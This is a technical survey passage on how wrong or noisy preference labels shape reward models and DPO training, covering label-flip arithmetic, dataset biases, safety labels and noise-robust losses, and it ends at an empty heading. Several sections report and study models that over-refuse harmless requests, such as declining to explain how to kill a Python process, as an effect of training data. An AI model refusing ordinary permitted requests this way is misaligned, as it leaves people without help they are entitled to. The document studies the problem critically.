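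The theorem gives little reassurance about errors that follow a pattern. Im and Li remark that it should still apply if each pair has its own flip probability, with ε set to the average, but that requires the probabilities to be unrelated to the pairs' content. In the invented dataset with the false links, the average flip probability was only 10.5%, yet the reward model learned the wrong order for an entire kind of response. The theorem also covers only the ranking of new pairs, not the text a model writes. Im and Li leave open whether it extends to reinforcement learning on fresh responses, where overrated answers cause most of their harm.

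### Why the results conflict

Researchers who flip labels usually start with data that already contains errors. If a share ε₁ of the labels is wrong and the researchers flip a random share ε₂, the combined rate is

ε₁(1 − ε₂) + ε₂(1 − ε₁)

Flipping 20% of the labels in a dataset that is already 20% wrong raises the error rate to 32%, not 40%, because some flips correct existing errors. On a graph of added noise, the points at 0% and 20% would then represent actual error rates of 20% and 32%. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, the 30% flips that Shen and colleagues added would bring its error rate to 40%. That could help explain why the Llama 2 7B reward model's performance fell so much on HH-RLHF and so little on LMSYS or UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by defining their starting labels as correct. Im and Li used Anthropic's evaluation statements because they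 considered HH-RLHF too noisy for a clean baseline.

Errors in the test labels make the damage look smaller than it is. If a quarter of the test labels are randomly flipped, measured accuracy changes by only half as much as true accuracy. Cho and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 63.3% to 57.0% on HH-RLHF, which at that error rate would correspond to a true fall of 12.6 points.

The measured effect of label errors also depends on the metric. Accuracy depends only on which response the reward model scores higher, so it can stay almost level while the gaps between scores shrink. A win rate also depends on how strongly the trained model favours the better response, and it falls sooner as errors increase. Randomly flipping 20% of labels may barely change a reward model's accuracy but lower the trained model's AlpacaEval win rate by seven points.

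The experiments that precisely measure how damage varies with the error rate all use artificial noise, most of it random. They include those by Shen, Afsharrad, Gao, Cho, Im and their colleagues, as well as newer work on training methods. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps chosen and rejected responses with a probability of 5% to 30%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) swaps them at a preset rate and changes nothing else in the training data. For one comparison that requires trustworthy labels, it also uses three language models to check 256 pairs from a dataset of Reddit summaries, and reverses any label that all three judge wrong. It doesn't correct the training pairs this way, so the artificial errors are added to data that may already have contained errors.

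Of the artificial errors in these experiments, only the length-based flips by Cho and colleagues consistently favour one kind of answer. They favour short answers, while real annotators more often favour long ones. Wang and colleagues, *Two Minds Better Than One*, Revel and colleagues, and Song and colleagues studied labels that people gave. For most of the confirmed errors, Song and colleagues' DPO-trained model ranked the answers in the opposite order to the label. But none of these studies had a fully correct version of HH-RLHF to train on for comparison, so they could show that certain labels conflict with the rest of the data without measuring how much all the errors together harm the trained model.

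## How do wrong safety labels change what a model refuses?

Wrong safety labels can make a model refuse too little or too much. If annotators prefer a harmful answer to a refusal, training makes the model more likely to comply with similar requests. If they mark harmless requests as unsafe, or prefer refusals to good answers, the model learns to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Researchers have fairly direct evidence that wrong labels make models refuse too little. Over-refusal has several other possible causes, and few studies separate them from label errors.

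### Why one error rate cannot predict the result

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, each with an answer and a refusal. In 80 of them the user wants help with fraud, so the refusal should win. In another 80 the user asks something harmless that sounds alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), so the answer should win. If 50 labels are wrong, the error rate is 5% wherever they fall, but the effect on the reward model depends on where they are:

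| Where the 50 errors fall | Fraud: labels favouring the answer | Alarming but harmless: labels favouring the refusal | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on fraud | 50 of 80 | 0 of 80 | To prefer helping with fraud |
| All on alarming but harmless questions | 0 of 80 | 50 of 80 | To prefer refusing them |
| Evenly across the dataset | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 | The right choice in both groups |

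If 50 of 80 labels favour the wrong response, the reward model scores that response about half a point higher than the right one, and RLHF with β = 0.2 multiplies its odds by about 13. Predicting what a model will refuse therefore requires two error rates for each kind of request, one for labels that wrongly favour refusing and one for labels that wrongly favour complying.

### What annotators reward in seven datasets

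Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out what a dataset's labels reward without deciding in advance what to look for. It has three steps:

1. They turned every response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learned to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit pushes each feature towards one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis, and its sign shows which response has more of it.
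2. GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the difference in a short phrase. A smaller model applied the phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept it only if the results correlated with the feature's values.
3. A regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. One was LMArena, a public site where users put their own prompts to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Here are some of the features that concern safety:

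| Dataset | What one response does and the other does not | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 points |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 points |

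The change in win rate is the difference between a response's win rate when it has the feature and its win rate when its rival has it instead. A refusal on LMArena therefore wins about 35% of the time against an equally long response that does not refuse. The preference for sexual content remained after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals does not fully explain it.

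HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses that declined violent or illegal requests, but they disliked evasive answers just as strongly, with a 14-point penalty for expressing uncertainty or deflecting. However, the features captured only 30% of a reward model's advantage over guessing on HH-RLHF, compared with 93% on LMArena.

Developers often mix such datasets, and the preferences can then cancel out. In the table, a refusal of a harmful request wins about 67% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF and 35% in LMArena. If both rates applied to the same requests, an equal mixture would give 51%, and a reward model would learn almost no preference for refusing. Adding more data from either source would change what the trained model refuses, even if every label were correct under its own dataset's instructions. The real effect is probably smaller, because the two datasets contain different requests and a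 reward model may partly learn to tell them apart.

### Reversing 1,000 votes

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the votes against refusals make a reward model less safe. They found the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a Llama 3.2 3B reward model on each version of the data. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 swaps, a gain of 37 percentage points (given as "+37%" in the paper's abstract). Scores on the other subjects, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

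The original score was far below chance, so training on the votes had made the reward model rate unsafe responses above safe ones. Swapping just 1,000 labels produced a large gain, even though the LMArena releases contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. The prompts and responses stayed the same, so the labels must have caused the difference. But the researchers tested only the reward model, and even the best version was wrong on more than half of the safety questions.

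Movva and colleagues also chose the pairs by the strength of a feature, without checking each one against safety guidelines. Some of the examples they print are requests for sexual stories that a model could reasonably decline to write. Others are merely crude or dark, such as requests for a script about a cartoon character with indigestion and an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers. If a developer's guidelines allow dark fiction, the refusal is the worse response, and swapping the label to prefer it creates an error that teaches over-refusal. Movva and colleagues report no separate test of over-refusal, so some of the safety gain may have come with more of it.

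The same 1,000 swaps changed the LMArena rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, enough to raise its expected win rate against an evenly matched model from 50% to about 66%. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. A developer that wants to rank high on the leaderboard therefore has a reason to make its model refuse less.

### Are votes against refusals errors?

LMArena asks users which reply is better, and a user who asked for a story answers honestly by choosing the story over a refusal. Asking voters to take more care would not change the result. The vote is an error only when a developer uses it as a safety label.

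People's behaviour outside LMArena suggests that many of these votes express real dissatisfaction. A model may refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared such conversations to measure how a refusal affects the user's chance of sending another message. In seven of the 13 cases with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 LMArena votes, in which refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, against 36% for other responses.

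Neither measure shows whether the refusal was right. Some users who send another message are only retrying the refused request, and some who leave made a harmful request that the developer wanted the model to refuse.

Satisfaction can also conflict with honesty. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the model had made up. Labels based on satisfaction would therefore reward a model for inventing an answer when it should admit that it cannot give one. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

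Asking raters about ethics instead of satisfaction may not solve the problem. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated how ethically appropriate a chatbot's responses were. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. Participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. Someone who votes against a curt refusal may therefore agree that the model should not have helped and object only to how it refused. To separate objections to the manner of a refusal from objections to refusing at all, a dataset would need pairs in which both responses refuse but one does so more considerately.

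### What models learned from HH-RLHF

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* reports a manual review of about 4,200 chosen responses from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with one reader per conversation. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by misunderstanding or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. Annotators had chosen them because the alternative was worse, so most of these labels may be correct as comparisons, like those that Kumar and colleagues discarded when they filtered the dataset.

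To see what a model learns from such data, the researchers trained three older models that had no earlier safety training. They used the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, or a filtered version that left out prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They first trained the models to imitate the chosen responses, then applied DPO. The imitation step treats every chosen response as a good example, including the 43.7% that were harmful.

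The researchers then measured refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them:

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
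| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data taught all three models to refuse, but they refused many safe prompts and still failed to refuse 37% to 56% of the unsafe ones. Some of the replies counted as refusals were probably expressions of confusion. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which can match replies such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, often in replies like this one, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part. The models probably learned to reply this way from the many failed responses that annotators had chosen.

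#### Uneven refusals across groups

Over-refusal also depended on which identity group the prompt mentioned. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older".

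The pattern broadly follows where the terms appear in the training data. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness part, where crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" are more common in ordinary requests for help. A model can therefore learn that some groups' names predict a refusal, even if every label is right.

Filtering out the identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts for nearly all groups, which supports this explanation. But it also reduced refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts in all three models, so part of the improvement may come from having less safety data. The experiment changed which prompts were used but corrected no labels, so it cannot show how much wrong labels contributed.

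### Over-refusal without wrong labels

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained on ratings from annotators who knew the safety guidelines and had practised on similar prompts for months. The first version refused every harmless request in the test set. Correct ratings alone would not have prevented this, because the data contained too few examples of a refusal getting a low rating on a harmless request, so the reward model got little training in scoring such refusals low.

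After Mu and colleagues repaired the data, their model gave no unsafe responses in a human evaluation but still refused about 15% of harmless requests. A model trained without safety data refused about 2% of harmless requests and gave unsafe responses about 6% of the time. Wrong labels may explain part of this difference. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured responses to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. A model trained on older safety data also refused too often, and some of the labels in that data had probably been correct until the guidelines changed. The team did not measure how much either problem contributed.

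#### Similar prompts

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to the way training a model on one prompt affects its responses to others. When a model learns to refuse prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), a measure of how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of toxic prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless lookalikes rose above 20%. K between toxic prompts and their lookalikes was high from the start and hardly changed during training.

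In the example with 80 fraud requests and 80 alarming but harmless questions, even perfect labels could not teach a reward model to treat the two groups differently if it could not distinguish them. It would be trained on 80 labels for refusing and 80 for answering, with no way to match each label to the right group.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to add a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of toxic and harmless prompts. They report less over-refusal on several benchmarks. The XSTest result is weak evidence, because the added stage used that benchmark's 250 safe prompts as training data.

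This experiment may also have contained label errors. Its toxic prompts came from HH-RLHF, whose red-team prompts include harmless questions, such as whether time flows only forward. If any of these were paired with refusals, the model was trained directly to refuse harmless questions. Training on those pairs probably makes a model refuse more harmless questions than training on refusals of toxic prompts does, because harmless questions resemble each other more closely than they resemble toxic prompts.

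Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a model can learn to refuse any prompt containing harmless phrases that appeared in harmful training prompts. In "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", for instance, only "breaking into a house" is a reason to refuse.

#### The form and number of refusals

The best-controlled evidence for another cause comes from Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and changed only how the training responses to the harmful requests were written. Every version still declined the same requests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest's safe prompts and two sets of harmful ones:

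| Training responses to harmful requests | Safe prompts answered | AdvBench (harmful) answered | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing stock openings such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" from the training examples, leaving only the reasons for refusing, nearly doubled the share of safe prompts the model answered and slightly increased its compliance with harmful ones. For example, the model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on stock refusals, but gave instructions after training on reasons alone. The labels stayed the same, so much of the over-refusal in models trained this way must come from the form of the examples.

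The amount of safety data also affects what a model refuses. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. Between 500 and 1,000 were enough to make LLaMA 7B much safer. With 2,000, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe questions, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Mu and colleagues later found a similar gap at OpenAI.

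For some ambiguous requests, neither answering nor refusing is clearly right. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 prompts that sound harmful but have a safe reading. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since replaced, fully complied with fewer than half. These results overstate how often the models refused ordinary requests, because the test included only prompts that at least one model had refused. Models refused less after training on responses that answered the safe reading and pointed out the risky one. A label that allows only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot specify such a response.

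### An experiment that would isolate label errors

There is very little direct evidence that label errors cause over-refusal. Movva and colleagues changed only labels, but they tested the opposite problem, chose which labels to change without checking each one, and did not train a language model on the changed data. The studies of over-refusal varied the prompts, the wording of refusals or the amount of data.

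A better experiment would start with several thousand pairs, each containing an answer and a refusal, divided equally between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. The pairs would come from a real dataset, so that they already had labels from ordinary annotators. Specialists would relabel them under written guidelines without seeing the original labels. Researchers would then train the same model on five versions of the data, with the same prompts and responses in the first four:

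- the specialists' labels
- the original annotators' labels
- the specialists' labels, with a fixed number reversed on harmful requests
- the specialists' labels, with the same number reversed on harmless requests
- the specialists' labels, with the pairs reversed in the third and fourth versions deleted instead

Comparing the first two versions would measure the effect of real errors, including any pattern in them. The third and fourth would measure the effect of each direction of error separately, and the last would show how much of the damage comes from losing correct labels rather than adding wrong ones. Each version would need several training runs because refusal rates vary between runs, and people would have to judge the replies to new harmful and harmless prompts. If similar prompts, stock refusals and gaps in the data cause most over-refusal, the model trained on the specialists'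 labels would refuse harmless requests almost as often as the one trained on the original labels.

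## Can a training method tolerate wrong labels?

Training can tolerate randomly flipped labels fairly well with enough data. Noise-robust losses change the training objective rather than the labels, so nobody has to identify which labels are wrong. Several of these losses beat ordinary DPO in experiments, but researchers had deliberately inserted many of the wrong labels. The same losses can make results worse when annotators share a bias.

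### Label smoothing

Let d be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one (in DPO, the model's probabilities imply these scores). The ordinary loss, −log σ(d), keeps falling as d grows, even when the label is wrong.

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in a 2023 note, mixes in the loss for the opposite order:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

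This is the soft-label loss with a guessed flip rate in place of a real split among annotators. With ε = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a gap d of 1.39, where σ(d) is 80%. If the gap grows beyond that, training shrinks it.

Label smoothing limits how far any one label can move the model, but it doesn't correct for flipped labels. On average, it has the same effect as flipping another 20% of the labels at random. A 20% flip rate alone shrinks a true gap of 3 to a fitted gap of 1.22, and smoothing shrinks it further, to 0.68.

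Duan and colleagues tried label smoothing on reward models without adding any flipped labels. The average RewardBench score fell from 64.5% to 61.1% in one of four set-ups and rose by 0.9 to 2.4 points in the other three.

### Subtracting the expected flips

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the loss for the opposite order instead of adding it. Writing ℓ(d) for −log σ(d), the loss is

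loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose response A is the correct choice and leads by d. The recorded label can then produce two losses:

- With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).
- With probability ε the label is flipped, and the loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(−d) − εℓ(d)] / (1 − 2ε).

The average loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. In that sum, the weight on ℓ(d) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1, and the weight on ℓ(−d) is [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 0. The average loss is therefore ℓ(d), the same loss a clean label would give.

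This correction makes individual losses much more variable. The last column shows the standard deviation of the loss for a pair with a gap of 2, whose clean loss is only 0.13:

| ε | Weight on the recorded order | Weight on the opposite order | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 4.90 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 9.95 |

At ε = 0.4, averaging out the extra variation takes about 13 times as many pairs as at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise, but several estimates for HH-RLHF are closer to 0.25.

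The robust loss is correct on average over many labels for the same pair, but most datasets have only one label per pair. The loss also has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. A large model can therefore keep lowering it by fitting every recorded label more strongly, including the wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues compare the methods by how strongly each pair pulls on the model. If p = σ(d) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the pull in ordinary DPO is 1 − p. Conservative DPO subtracts ε from this, and robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, the pulls are:

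| Gap in favour of the recorded label | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |

Robust DPO gives the most weight to the labels that the model most strongly contradicts, which are the most likely to be wrong. It works only because correct labels on similar pairs also get more weight and outnumber the flipped ones.

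### Limiting the pull of a suspect label

A different approach fits the probability of the recorded label after random flips:

loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

With ε = 0.2, this loss cannot exceed 1.61, however strongly the model disagrees with the label. At a gap of −3, its gradient magnitude is 0.12, compared with 0.95 for ordinary DPO. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that this loss is the exact negative log-likelihood when the flip rate is known, and that the conservative loss is an upper bound on it.

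Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the same loss by another route. They write it as

loss = −log[(e^d + a)/(e^d + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε)

which differs from the likelihood only by a constant. They call it URM when it trains a reward model and UDPO when it replaces the DPO loss. "Unbiased" here means that the best-fitting gap is the one clean labels would give. In robust DPO, the average loss itself is also unbiased.

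Other methods change how much each pair counts. According to Luo and colleagues, ROPO gives every pair a weight of zero or more and keeps a fixed amount of the data. In the simplest scheme of this kind, a method that keeps eight of ten pairs would ignore the two with the highest losses. ROPO can discard a wrong label, but it can't learn from the reversed label. A high loss may also come from a correct label on a difficult pair. Dr. DPO, the method in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), reweights the data to guard against the worst plausible noise, without estimating which labels are wrong.

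### A wrong guess at the flip rate

Robust DPO and the likelihood loss both need a value for ε, which developers rarely know. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 1 and 10% of labels are flipped. With unlimited data, both losses would fit these gaps:

| Assumed ε | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.44 |
| 0.30 | 3.23 |
| 0.44 | No limit |

Underestimating the flip rate ε leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while overestimating it exaggerates the preference. Wang, Liu and colleagues nevertheless prove that overestimating ε does no harm with their loss, and they recommend a = 0.8, which corresponds to a flip rate of 44%. Their proof assumes that every annotator would choose the same response if there were no flips, in which case the gap should be unlimited. But if annotators genuinely disagree and split 60–40, a = 0.8 still drives the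 gap towards infinity, because the loss treats any majority above 56% as unanimous.

The high setting works across many noise levels because the loss, suitably rescaled, behaves like 1 − p as the assumed rate approaches 50%. Random flips at rate ε turn the average of this loss into ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − p), which is lowest at the same point for every ε below 50%. The developer therefore doesn't need to know ε, but the model loses the information about how strongly people prefer one response.

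Correcting for a single flip rate cannot repair a bias that most annotators share. In the invented dataset where 70% of annotators prefer a response with a made-up link, ordinary training scores that response 0.85 points too high relative to the honest one. Correcting for 20% random flips raises the error to 1.61 points. With β = 0.2, RLHF would then multiply the odds of the made-up link by about 3,100 instead of 70.

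### A separate flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues let the flip probability ε vary from pair to pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, predicts ε with a logistic regression on six numbers: the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the model, and of their implied rewards. The predicted ε then goes into the likelihood loss. If it exceeds 50%, the model learns the opposite of the label.

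Training alternates between two steps. First the regression learns which pairs look flipped while the language model stays fixed, and then the language model learns from the corrected loss while the regression stays fixed. Each step depends on the other being roughly right, so training begins with a warm-up for the regression. In one test with 20% of the labels flipped, the warm-up raised the win rate from 53% to 83%.

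The regression can't represent a preference for long answers. It uses the size of the length difference but not its direction, so that swapping the two responses doesn't change the prediction. It can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that they are unreliable when the chosen response is the longer one.

#### How much one label can reveal

A method that judges each pair separately also has a statistical limit on how accurately it can detect flipped labels. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows the true gap d and must decide whether a single observed label was flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, even the best rule is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Their theorem guarantees recovery of every flip among n pairs only when all the gaps exceed about log n. For the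 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, that threshold is about 12 points, far more than most pairs could have.

With a flip rate of 20%, a label that contradicts the true gap is more likely to be an honest minority choice than a flip if the gap is below 1.39. Reversing every label that contradicts a good model's prediction would therefore erase many sincere preferences.

Their own method, RW-DPO, tries to avoid this by leaving most labels alone. It starts from an ordinary DPO fit and gives each label a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. A stronger contradiction lowers the weight, and at 0 the method treats the label as reversed. The researchers prove that it finds reversed labels with large enough gaps, but only in a simplified linear model and only if the initial fit points in the right direction.

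### Leaving inconsistent items unmatched

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, is based on optimal transport. The classic problem is to move piles of earth into holes with the least total effort, which depends on how far each load travels. In SelectiveRM, the piles are labelled responses and the holes are the reward model's predictions. The distance between a label and a prediction is small if the two responses have similar meanings and the prediction agrees with the label.

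Suppose a dataset contains five nearly identical refusals, four labelled "safe" and one "unsafe", and a model gives each a 90% chance of being safe. Matching a "safe" label gives a loss of 0.11, and matching the "unsafe" label gives a loss of 2.30. If every label has to be matched, the average loss is 0.54. If only 80% have to be matched, the plan with the lowest loss leaves out the "unsafe" label, which then has no effect on training.

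With N responses, the cost of matching label i to prediction j is

C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

Here z_i is the embedding of response i, r_i is its label, r̂_j is the model's prediction for response j, and ℓ is the loss between them. The method chooses non-negative amounts T_ij that minimise the sum of T_ij · C_ij. No label or prediction can contribute more than 1/N, and the amounts must add up to κ, the share of the data to keep. The reward model then trains on the sum of T_ij · ℓ(r_i, r̂_j), and the process repeats. Because a label can be matched to the prediction for a similar response, the model's prediction for a mislabelled item may be trained on the labels of similar responses.

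Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate. For HH-RLHF, that would discard 39% of the data on the strength of an unreliable estimate. They tested the method on the three datasets with low estimates, after flipping 20% of the labels in each class. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the unaltered test labels that the predictions explain:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
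|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Best competing method | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Older methods also achieved most of the improvement over the ordinary loss. On HelpSteer, transport reached 0.259 without excluding any items, so comparing meanings helped on its own.

The inserted noise was severe. The reported errors imply that only about 10% of HelpSteer's test responses belong to the "good" class. If the training set is similar, flipping 20% of each class leaves more than two wrong "good" labels for every correct one. Pan and colleagues also report results at a 5% flip rate, but none without inserted flips, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps with the labels as published.

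The reward models were also used to train language models, including Qwen2.5 7B. Its share of safe responses on 2,000 HarmBench attacks was 72.7% with ordinary reward training and 74.5% with SelectiveRM, a difference that could be due to chance. On FFT, a test of toxic requests, the share rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

SelectiveRM scores single responses, so it would need changes to use labels that only record which of two responses is better. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones. When most annotators share a bias, the method will therefore tend to leave out the labels of the few who don't.

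### Results with inserted flips

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random, and GPT-5 compared the trained model's responses with those of the starting model. These are the trained model's win rates, in percent:

| Method | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
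|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

UDPO's average was 14.5 points above ordinary DPO's, but only 1.2 above robust DPO's and 0.6 above Dr. DPO's. Its lead over those two was larger with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, where it averaged 79.4%, compared with 76.6% for Dr. DPO and 74.5% for robust DPO. With 1,000 test prompts, a gap of less than about three points in any one column could be due to chance.

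The new loss also improved reward models. When Qwen3 1.7B was trained by reinforcement learning on their scores, the new loss raised its win rate from 55.0% to 60.3% without inserted flips, and from 48.5% to 56.5% with 40% of labels flipped. Three people checked one DPO comparison at the 40% flip rate, using 100 prompts, and gave UDPO a win rate of 67.6% against 62.6% for ordinary DPO. GPT-5's evaluation also favored UDPO, but 100 prompts are too few to establish a five-point difference.

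The researchers also tested label flips that were more likely when a reward model gave the two responses similar scores. With an average of 40% of labels flipped, Qwen's win rate was 68.0% with UDPO, 63.7% with robust DPO and 56.4% with ordinary DPO. These flips depend on the content of the pair, but they don't favour any particular kind of response.

Xu and colleagues got quite different results for the older methods. They inserted flips into UltraFeedback and had language models judge the responses against those of the starting model. Their win rates, in percent, were:

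| Method | Pythia 1B, 20% | Pythia 1B, 40% | Llama 3.1 8B, 20% | Llama 3.1 8B, 40% | Mistral 7B, 20% | Mistral 7B, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 56.4 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 35.4 |
| Conservative DPO | 66.1 | 67.1 | 64.5 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 34.6 |
| Robust DPO | 54.9 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| ROPO | 65.6 | 67.3 | 62.8 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 36.4 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 66.9 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

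Robust DPO beat conservative DPO in all of Wang, Liu and colleagues' comparisons but lost to it in five of Xu and colleagues' six. The kind of noise may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues scored each pair using the same kinds of features that their method uses, then flipped the label of every pair whose score passed a threshold, so all the labels past that threshold were wrong. Robust DPO assumes that correct labels outnumber flipped ones among similar pairs, and that assumption fails for these pairs.

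This design strongly favours a method that predicts flips from features. The researchers made the task somewhat harder by giving their regression only the length features in these tests, but the flips still followed a clear pattern. Real annotators' mistakes are unlikely to follow a threshold so neatly. In the Pythia results, ordinary DPO's win rate was eight points higher with 40% flips than with 20%, although its accuracy on test pairs fell from 58.6% to 51.9%. Differences of a few points between these win rates therefore mean little.

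### Gains without inserted flips

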